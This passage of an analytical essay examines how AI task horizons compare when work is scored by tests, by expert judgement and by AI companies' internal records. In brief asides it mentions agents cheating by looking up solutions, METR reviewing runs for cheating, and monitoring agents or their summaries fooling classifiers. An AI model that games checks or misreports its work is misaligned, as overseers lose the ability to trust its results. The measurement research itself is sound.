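The odds of passing are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38, and their natural logarithm is 0.32. The adjusted odds of merging are 0.33 / 0.67, or 0.49, with a logarithm of −0.71. The logarithms differ by 1.03, and dividing by the slope β of 0.6 gives about 1.7 doublings, so the horizon by tests is 3.3 times as long as the horizon by merging. If the typical task took a person 30 minutes, the two horizons would be about 44 and 13 minutes. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon about six months later under the maintainers' standard.

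The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the adjustment for human patches, the ratio would be about 6. With the adjustment but a slope of 0.3, it would be about 11. METR avoided assuming a slope by fitting separate curves to each model's results:

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
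| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

Every model has a longer horizon when its work is scored by tests than when it is scored by people, and METR considers this difference in level its most reliable finding about horizons. The ratios between the two horizons are uncertain. METR had to extrapolate many of the horizons because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

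The ratios probably also overstate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's own tasks hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, the range that contains all of the maintainer-scored horizons. A slightly stricter standard can therefore shorten the horizon a great deal. The same standard might shorten horizons of many hours by a smaller proportion, although longer patches offer more opportunities for mistakes. The human patches in this sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study, where no AI solution was mergeable.

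### Whether the gap is growing

METR's evidence on growth rates is much weaker. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test-pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model that was not the best on the benchmark when it was released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test-pass rates.

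The horizons are even less informative about growth. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from 158 months shorter under the tests to 2 months longer. In METR's fitted horizons, the ratio grew from 2 to 5 between the first two models, but among the later Anthropic models it rose from 5 to 9 and then fell to 6. Almost all of the increase in the ratio therefore depends on the first model, whose horizons of 4 and 2 minutes are among the hardest to estimate.

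The changing reasons for rejection suggest that models may first learn to pass the tests and then meet the other standards a generation later, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

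The messiness ratings by Kwa and colleagues also suggest a gap in level more than a gap in rate of improvement. Newer models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If the rate gap were large, they should have improved faster on the cleaner tasks.

But the tasks covered only the lower half of the 16-point messiness scale, and a small difference in growth rates within that range could become large for messier work. If each point of messiness added 5% to a doubling time of seven months, and the two halves of the tasks averaged 2 and 5 points, their doubling times would be 7.7 and 8.75 months. After two years, the horizon on the cleaner half would have grown by a factor only about 30% larger than the horizon on the messier half, which would be hard to detect. Yet the horizon on tasks with 12 points, a plausible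 rating for writing a research paper, would double every 11.2 months.

### Newer models under maintainers' standards

METR's maintainers reviewed no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into written criteria. Tests check what the code does, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. A solution scores zero if it misses any criterion the maintainers consider essential.

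In one task, the agent had to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The result looked the same on the screen, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. This solution did not meet the maintainers' criteria.

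Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest of the 150 tasks, compared with 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the stricter standard cannot explain the whole difference. By October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revised version of the first benchmark and 45.5% on a new, harder one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version also gives a score of zero to agents that unfairly look up solutions online.

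If the score of 54.6% also refers to the 100 hardest tasks, the best result rose by 20 points in under five months. If the scores are treated as success rates, with a slope of 0.6, this rise would be about 1.4 doublings of the task horizon, or one every 3.3 months. That is close to the growth rate on METR's checkable tasks, with no sign of a ceiling. But the benchmark changed between the two results, and its scores combine correctness with quality, so the models may have improved mostly at writing code that works.

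FrontierCode also makes the maintainers' judgement partly checkable. Once they have written the criteria, a program and an AI judge can score any number of solutions, and a developer could use similar criteria as training rewards. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. This is expensive, but a developer would need this work only once per task rather than for every attempt.

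### The objection that METR's tasks are unrealistic

Critics doubt that even METR's trend for checkable work is a good guide to real software engineering. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, because those tasks are closer to real work. Long tasks must account for much of the low figure, though, since success on the messy tasks under an hour had risen by 40 points. METR's paper lists ways its tasks are easier than real ones. For example, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and no task involves working or competing with other agents.

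Witkin's other main objection is to the human completion times. METR recruited people mostly through its staff's professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour with bonuses for speed. On issues from METR's own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. If the contractors' times are too long, the horizons are also too long.

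METR replies in its paper that even if every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would still lead to very capable systems within a decade. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so systems would reach any given horizon 23 months later at the original doubling time of seven months, or 12 months later at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

Witkin answers that the error may not be the same for all tasks. If experts were twice as fast as METR's recruits on a 10-minute task but eight times as fast on a 640-minute one, the corrected times would be 5 and 80 minutes. Growth that looked like six doublings would then be only four, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.4 months.

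This could distort the growth rate as well as the level of the horizons, but doubling times barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Witkin expects the correction to lower them. Part of Witkin's objection remains open, because the reanalysis could not test whether the people who did short tasks differed in skill from those who did long ones.

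Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Witkin identified 35 groups of tasks in METR's main software collection, 11 of which had public solutions. Kwa and colleagues partly address this with the issues from METR's own software, which models could not have seen in training. AI systems did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the engineers' times would predict. This supports using horizons to compare AI with a skilled newcomer, but the sample was small.

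Scoring work both ways requires tasks that tests can score, and better human times would not remove this limitation. For the 2025 study, METR chose issues for which developers had already written tests, and it notes that such issues may be more clearly defined than most programming work. Deciding which feature to build, or whether to build it at all, comes before anyone can write a test.

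## Tasks that only expert judgement can score

Researchers have to ask experts to grade AI on decisions such as whether a feature is worth building or a research question is worth asking, because no test suite can score them. METR's capability update of November 2026 included tasks of this kind alongside a harder set of checkable tasks.

### Horizons on METR's longer tasks

METR's new set includes much longer tasks than its old one. METR requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

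Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on the new checkable tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. They estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. A doubling time of 2.1 months would multiply the horizon by about 52 in a year, and one of 4.9 months by about 5.5. On the coding and optimisation tasks, the agents usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

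Kinniment and colleagues also compared tasks that take people equally long but differ in cost. Agents succeeded somewhat less often on the costlier tasks, but the doubling times were similar, which is the pattern of a level gap. This result bears on the claim about verification only if the costlier tasks are also harder to check, and costly tasks can be easy to check. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, for example, but a program can score the result in seconds. Similar doubling times are also consistent with a moderate rate gap. Doubling times of 3 and 4.5 months would both fall within the overall interval, but after a year one horizon would have grown 16-fold and the other about 6-fold.

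Other attempts to find what makes a task easy for AI have had little success. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong analysis, starts from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. METR had made a similar guess about why agents do better on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, than on METR's own tasks. MirrorCode gives a precise specification that a program can check, but AI companies may also have trained on similar tasks. The analysis found little or no support for any of the simple explanations it tested. Its author mostly attributes this to limits in the data and method, so the result is weak evidence against the verification explanation.

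The human completion times used to calculate long horizons are another source of error. One approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the task lengths would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. That estimate is for the older tasks, but if the same correction applied to the new ones, a 27-hour horizon would fall to about 19 hours. At the current doubling time, models would then reach a given horizon just under two months later than the uncorrected figures imply, or nearly five months later with a 60% correction.

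A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the older tasks were public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons little but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, because it had done very well on a small group of public research tasks. METR thought those scores were legitimate. By contrast, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. That calculation covers random errors, which partly cancel out over many tasks, but a bias in the times of the longest tasks would not cancel out.

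### Designing an evaluation

Even METR's checkable tasks need some human review. On the older set, METR runs each model six times per task, about 1,000 runs in all. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and reviewers examine those runs. On a judgement task, an expert has to examine every result, or at least supply the standard for grading it.

In one of METR's judgement tasks, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers decide whether the design is good enough to be useful. Designing one is difficult for people too, because a good evaluation has to measure an ability that matters, be hard but not impossible, and leave no easy way to score well without that ability. Some faults in a design appear only after many models have taken the test. All six physics benchmarks in the expert audit, for example, turned out to have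 faults.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In apparent conflict with this, it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

The most likely explanation is that the verdict on usefulness concerns individual designs, while the grade describes a model's general standard. A model whose designs cluster around the bar could get a borderline grade without producing any that METR would want to use. The verdict may also cover older models whose designs were worse. Either way, the models have improved over the past year but have not yet done work that METR's staff would adopt.

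The number of designs reviewed also matters. If reviewers had read 20 designs and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A low success rate would be a serious weakness in a human employee, but less so in a model that can produce hundreds of designs. Experts would then have to do the work of finding the useful ones.

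The bar is an absolute standard, so this task does not directly compare models with people. For a direct comparison, METR would need skilled researchers to design evaluations under the same conditions and reviewers to grade all the designs without knowing who wrote each one. Some of the human designs would probably fall below the bar too, just as maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches in METR's earlier study.

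### Rating philosophical arguments

In another judgement task, models assess work instead of producing it. They scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. The task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of arguments that people have rated. METR (2026) named it among the five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

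Another of the five tasks, the NanoGPT Speedrun, can be scored by timing. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible, and METR used a version with a limited budget. No comparable measurement can show that one philosophical argument is stronger than another, so the standard has to come from human ratings. When a model's judgement differs from those ratings, the model may be wrong, or the raters may have missed something.

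Philosophy is relevant to AI development because researchers often have to assess an argument before any experiment can test it, such as when they decide whether a result from small models should hold for large ones. METR chose its tasks to learn whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. An agent that ran experiments well but could not tell which arguments to trust would need close human direction. METR had ten business days of access, so its findings were preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

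Across their judgement tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents are improving even on the work that is hardest to verify, though they still seem to have worse judgement than experts where feedback is neither clear nor fast. The improvement counts against the idea that models have already reached a ceiling. It does not distinguish a level gap from a rate gap, because a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be measured in doublings. Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

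### Choosing between research proposals

Choosing which project to pursue is one of the hardest parts of research to check, and a poor choice can waste months of good work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this skill in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

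Baig and colleagues spent most of their effort obtaining meaningful labels. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research programme at Anthropic. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that could have motivated it, and the team added some questions of its own. The same model then wrote new proposals answering these questions. Four safety researchers read three proposals for each question and scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

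Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. When they were strongly confident in their revised preferences, they agreed 68% of the time. Some disagreements had been about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which brought the estimate to 77%.

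The benchmark therefore consists of the clearest choices. Experts disagree about many of the others, so nobody can say whether a model chose correctly in those cases. The models' low scores are more striking because the choices are clear, but for the same reason the 77% does not measure how well researchers agree on ordinary decisions.

The 77% figure comes from an indirect comparison. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one researcher's score from the other discussion pair, then checked whether the higher of the two scores matched the label. The two scores could come from different people, one of whom may have been a harsher grader. When they used only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement rose to 83%, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualified.

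Disagreement between researchers also limits the score that even a perfect judge could reach. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For agreement of 77%, q is about 0.87. A judge who was always right would match the labels about 87% of the time, and a model that matched 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time. By this calculation, errors in the labels make the gap between models and people look like 17 points when it is 23. The calculation would be wrong if researchers shared mistaken preferences, because they would then agree more often than they were right.

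With so few pairs, chance has a large effect. Someone who guessed on all 92 would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Claude Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range. A single guesser would do that well about 4% of the time, but if ten models guessed independently, at least one would do so about a third of the time. Most of the other models scored within the range of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at agentic work.

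The benchmark is also too small to show whether newer models judge proposals better than older ones. Each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the benchmark could easily miss a 10-point improvement. Reliably detecting a difference of that size between two models would take about 400 pairs. Models that lead on agentic work score near chance here, which is consistent with a ceiling but also with slow improvement that the benchmark can't detect.

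The models may also have more ability than the test shows. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A researcher would also consider whether the project is likely to work and whether the result would matter. Better instructions might correct this overemphasis.

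A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time to think. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while the model wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. With more time, models might do better by checking whether somebody had already tried an idea. Researchers' preferences could also change, which would change the labels. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' quick impressions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

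### Professional work graded by people

Far more people do professional work than AI safety research, and experts can often judge a finished report or spreadsheet without waiting years for the outcome. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied their own results. A typical task took them about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared a model's result with the human one without knowing which was which.

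In the first tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5 in 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

This is fast growth for work that people grade. If each comparison counts as a success or a failure, the odds of success for OpenAI's models rose from 0.63 to 4.9 in seven months. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the task horizon would have doubled about 3.4 times, or once every two months, which is faster than the trend on METR's checkable tasks. With a slope twice as steep, it would have doubled once every four months. The true slope is unknown, and beating a professional is not the same as completing a task, so the calculation cannot give a real doubling time. But it gives no evidence that models improve more slowly when experts grade the work.

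Several features of GDPval help the models. Each task comes with written instructions and the necessary files, so the model does not have to find out what the client wants. It delivers its work once and does not have to respond to comments. OpenAI also develops the models, and a company can train on similar tasks with rubrics or a judge model supplying the reward. Two professionals who compared the same results agreed only about 71% of the time, so the grading is also noisy.

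The Remote Labor Index produced very different results in 2025. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system in the first tests, the agent Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

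These percentages correspond to six and nine projects, too few to show a growth rate. They do suggest that horizons are much shorter on these projects than on software tasks. If every project had taken the median time and the slope were 0.6, Claude Opus 4.5's score would imply a horizon of about 16 minutes. METR's estimate for the same model on software tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, about 18 times as long. These agents are much older than the models in METR's November update, so their scores are a baseline for measuring growth, not a guide to what current models can do.

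The difficulty of checking is unlikely to explain most of that gap. The freelance projects often required an agent to produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional models, and AI models perceive images much less reliably than text. Some submissions failed because files were corrupt or missing, which a program could have detected at once. The evaluators also agreed with one another about 94% of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders did, perhaps because most of the AI work was clearly inadequate.

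Expert grading covers very different kinds of work. The instructions for a GDPval task describe the desired result, and an expert can tell fairly soon whether the model delivered it. Writing a research proposal includes deciding what result would be worth having, and even the person who decides may not learn for years whether they were right. The rapid gains on GDPval and the chance-level scores on *TASTE* fit METR's finding that agents' judgement is weakest where feedback is neither clear nor fast. The difference between the two could also reflect developers' priorities, because customers pay for reports and spreadsheets.

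### Why judgement has no time horizon

None of these tests of judgement yields a time horizon, and adding more tasks would not necessarily produce one. As with METR's questions about long videos, how long a task takes is a poor guide to how hard it is. Choosing between two research proposals takes a few minutes, but it requires knowledge of the field and a sense of which ideas tend to work. Someone without that experience might choose no better if given a whole day.

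When task length hardly affects difficulty, a modest change in the success rate produces an enormous change in the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6 in the horizon formula, its horizon is about 1.6 hours, and if its success rate were 40%, the horizon would be about 38 minutes. If length mattered so little that the slope were only 0.05, the same success rates would give horizons of 276 hours and 13 seconds. Using a different group of graders could easily change the success rate by that much.

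The calculation does not reveal this, because the fitted curve still gives a number. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show how closely difficulty follows human time, especially when researchers propose new horizon benchmarks or add longer tasks to old ones. If difficulty does not rise with human time, a success rate or a rate of agreement with experts is less misleading than a horizon, though it cannot be compared directly with METR's 3.6 months.

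Grades from different years are also hard to compare because the reviewers' standards may change. METR's staff may expect more from an AI-designed evaluation in 2026 than they did in 2025, in which case the grades would understate the models' improvement. They may also have grown used to the models' style and become more lenient. To address this, the same reviewers could grade a mix of designs from older and newer models without being told which model produced each one. This would show whether the newer designs are better, though still not by how many doublings.

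A larger test with 400 pairs of new proposals would take more than 500 hours of expert time, at ten minutes per proposal and four researchers for each. The researchers would then discard the pairs on which they disagreed. Reusing proposals in several pairs, as Baig and colleagues did, saves time but makes the results less independent. A developer could use the labels as training rewards, as with FrontierCode's criteria, but the model would then learn to predict what these researchers prefer. Somebody would have to carry out the projects, including some that the researchers had rejected, to learn whether those preferences lead to good research.

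## Records of AI use inside AI companies

AI companies have much larger samples of work than expert-graded evaluations do, because their researchers give agents real tasks every day and the software records them. These records can include tasks that nobody specified clearly enough to test. If AI systems are much weaker at such work, agents should do worse inside the companies than METR's horizons suggest. If there is also a rate gap, the companies' results should fall further behind METR's trend with each generation of models.

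### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) includes estimates of how often coding agents finish a delegated task without a person stepping in. OpenAI had described its approach in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The data covered most use of coding agents in its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a related study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, used an automated pipeline to estimate how long tasks would take "an experienced human".

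The September figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the hard-to-check work. A log can show whether a broken experiment ran after an agent repaired it, but not whether the agent's suggestion for the next experiment was good. High-level planning also made up very little of the agents' output. The delegated tasks are probably messier than METR's, but most of those OpenAI could score still had outcomes that someone could determine.

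### The rise from March to October

OpenAI changed its method for the November report and applied the new one to both March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows are rough horizons, calculated by drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

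| Measure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours finished unassisted | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours finished unassisted | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. If the slope had stayed at METR's usual 0.6, the horizon would have grown from about 40 minutes to 2.5 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as on METR's checkable tasks. The 50% horizon therefore gives little sign of a large gap in growth rates.

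The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. But this figure is sensitive to small changes in the data. Agents were far from 80% success on tasks of several hours, so the calculation has to extend the curve down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If success on the longer tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

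OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. That change alone could account for the whole rise in success rates. If agents always succeeded on 70% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, overall success would climb from 23% to 46% as the share of routine tasks grew from 6% to 52%. However, OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which suggests a shift toward harder work. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, the success rates would understate the agents' improvement.

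The choice of tasks has distorted other measurements of AI at work. METR (2026), an update on a study of software developers' productivity, found that developers were keeping tasks out of the study when they expected AI to help most, and concluded that the estimated benefit was probably too low. At OpenAI, by contrast, researchers may delegate the tasks they expect agents to finish, which would make the recorded success rates higher than the rates for research as a whole.

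The classifier adds its own errors. If it recognised 95% of successes but also passed 15% of failures, measured success rates of 23% and 46% would correspond to true rates of 10% and 39%. Both measured rates would be too high, but the true improvement of 29 percentage points would be larger than the measured 23. A classifier that became easier to fool as agents wrote more convincing summaries would overstate the improvement, and measured rates could rise even if true rates did not. This problem is worst for hard-to-check work, because the classifier has less evidence besides the agent's own account.

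### Success by kind of work

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unassisted on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. Agents may have completed some of the other 75% after a researcher stepped in, although the description of Udinmwen (2026), *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, treats them all as failures. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

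Ease of checking seems to predict the opposite order. A program can compare the output and speed of new inference code with those of an older version known to be correct. An agent watching a training run has to judge whether an odd curve is a fault or noise, and a fault it misses may stay hidden for days.

The order could instead reflect task length. With a slope of 0.6, the difference between 79% and 25% corresponds to about four doublings of task length, so length alone would explain it if the coding tasks typically took 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks, such as four hours to write a piece of serving code and 15 minutes to look over a run.

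Monitoring may also be easy to score well on. If three quarters of checks find nothing wrong, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 75% of the time. A classifier can detect when inference code crashes or gives the wrong output, but it may miss that a monitoring agent overlooked a fault. If so, work on inference code would be graded more strictly than monitoring because its failures are easier to check.

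Inference code is also more expensive to check than it first appears. Some errors appear only when many processors work together under heavy use, so a realistic test for them needs expensive hardware. A developer training on such tasks would get a reliable reward but could run fewer attempts, as with the long computer-use tasks. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence against the verification explanation. It would be more useful to know how fast success rose for each kind of work among tasks of equal length.

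Interviews with OpenAI's researchers bear more directly on the parts of research that are hard to check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

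The difference between one model and the next suggests that agents have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. But ideas about pretraining are unusually easy to test, because a researcher can train a small model with the proposed change and measure how well it predicts text. An agent can therefore propose many ideas and keep those that work. A company has no such test for deciding which question to study over the next year.

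### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. It uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from the documentation of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the extrapolated horizon and OpenAI's internal horizon both doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's would lag by about 18 months.

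The longer horizons in this comparison are estimates based on models' scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, not measurements by METR. The factors of 33 and 41 compare horizons for the same models. Naam also gives factors of 133 and 177, which compare the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest model in September. These larger factors combine the difference between benchmarks and real work with the difference between one company's models and the best available.

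The estimate of 26.7 hours also looks too high. The longest horizon Kinniment and colleagues measured in November was about that long, but at 50% success, which corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%. Naam's factor of 133 implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and 5.4 hours is 27 times that. The factor of 33 is therefore plausible, and 133 is probably several times too large.

Naam's article responds to three objections: that the capabilities index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and the figures from OpenAI and Google don't measure how Anthropic's agents perform. The objection about impossible tasks matters most at high success rates. People have usually completed METR's tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix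 a fault that lies elsewhere or to use data it cannot reach.

If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its odds of success on those would have to be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which would shorten the horizon by a further factor of five. The comparison is less sensitive to this problem at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's figures for October.

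The human times also differ. METR's are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers on METR's software. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its tasks are harder than METR tasks of the same stated length. Correcting for a 5- to 18-fold difference would cut the factor of 33 to between 2 and 7, similar to the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments on software patches. OpenAI's figures also count a task against the agent when a researcher steps in, even if the agent might have finished alone.

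Naam argues that real work is messier than benchmarks, so the comparison intentionally includes differences between tasks other than checkability. The internal records support this argument, but they do not separate the effect of checkability from that of unclear requests or missing context. The length of task horizons probably differs between benchmarks and real work, by anywhere from a few-fold to about thirtyfold.

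Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. The rough horizons for March and October show the same slow growth at 80% success but much faster growth at 50%. Agents may have become better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. Or a fixed share of requests may fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a misunderstanding or a lack of access. Either explanation would matter to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised, but neither shows that all hard-to-check work is improving slowly.

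### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study how much AI speeds up research, which success rates on delegated tasks do not show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

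METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

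METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. A company that gains computing power and staff while it adopts AI agents would speed up somewhat even without the agents, and METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to compare with.

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence behind these conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

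The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

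A doubling of progress does not require AI to be good at the hard-to-check parts of research. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest as it was, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would go only twice as fast. In METR's figures, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, a speed-up of roughly 1.7. AI could have produced this speed-up without helping to choose research directions, as long as coding, running experiments and other routine work made up at least 42% of the total.

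The formula treats research as a fixed mixture of tasks, but real researchers can adapt. If experiments become quick and easy to run, they can try several directions instead of working out which is best, so faster routine work partly makes up for slow judgement. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed on LessWrong how much non-coding work limits the benefit of faster coding, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The disagreement matters for hard-to-check work because a strict bottleneck would stop the acceleration once AI had taken over the routine part.

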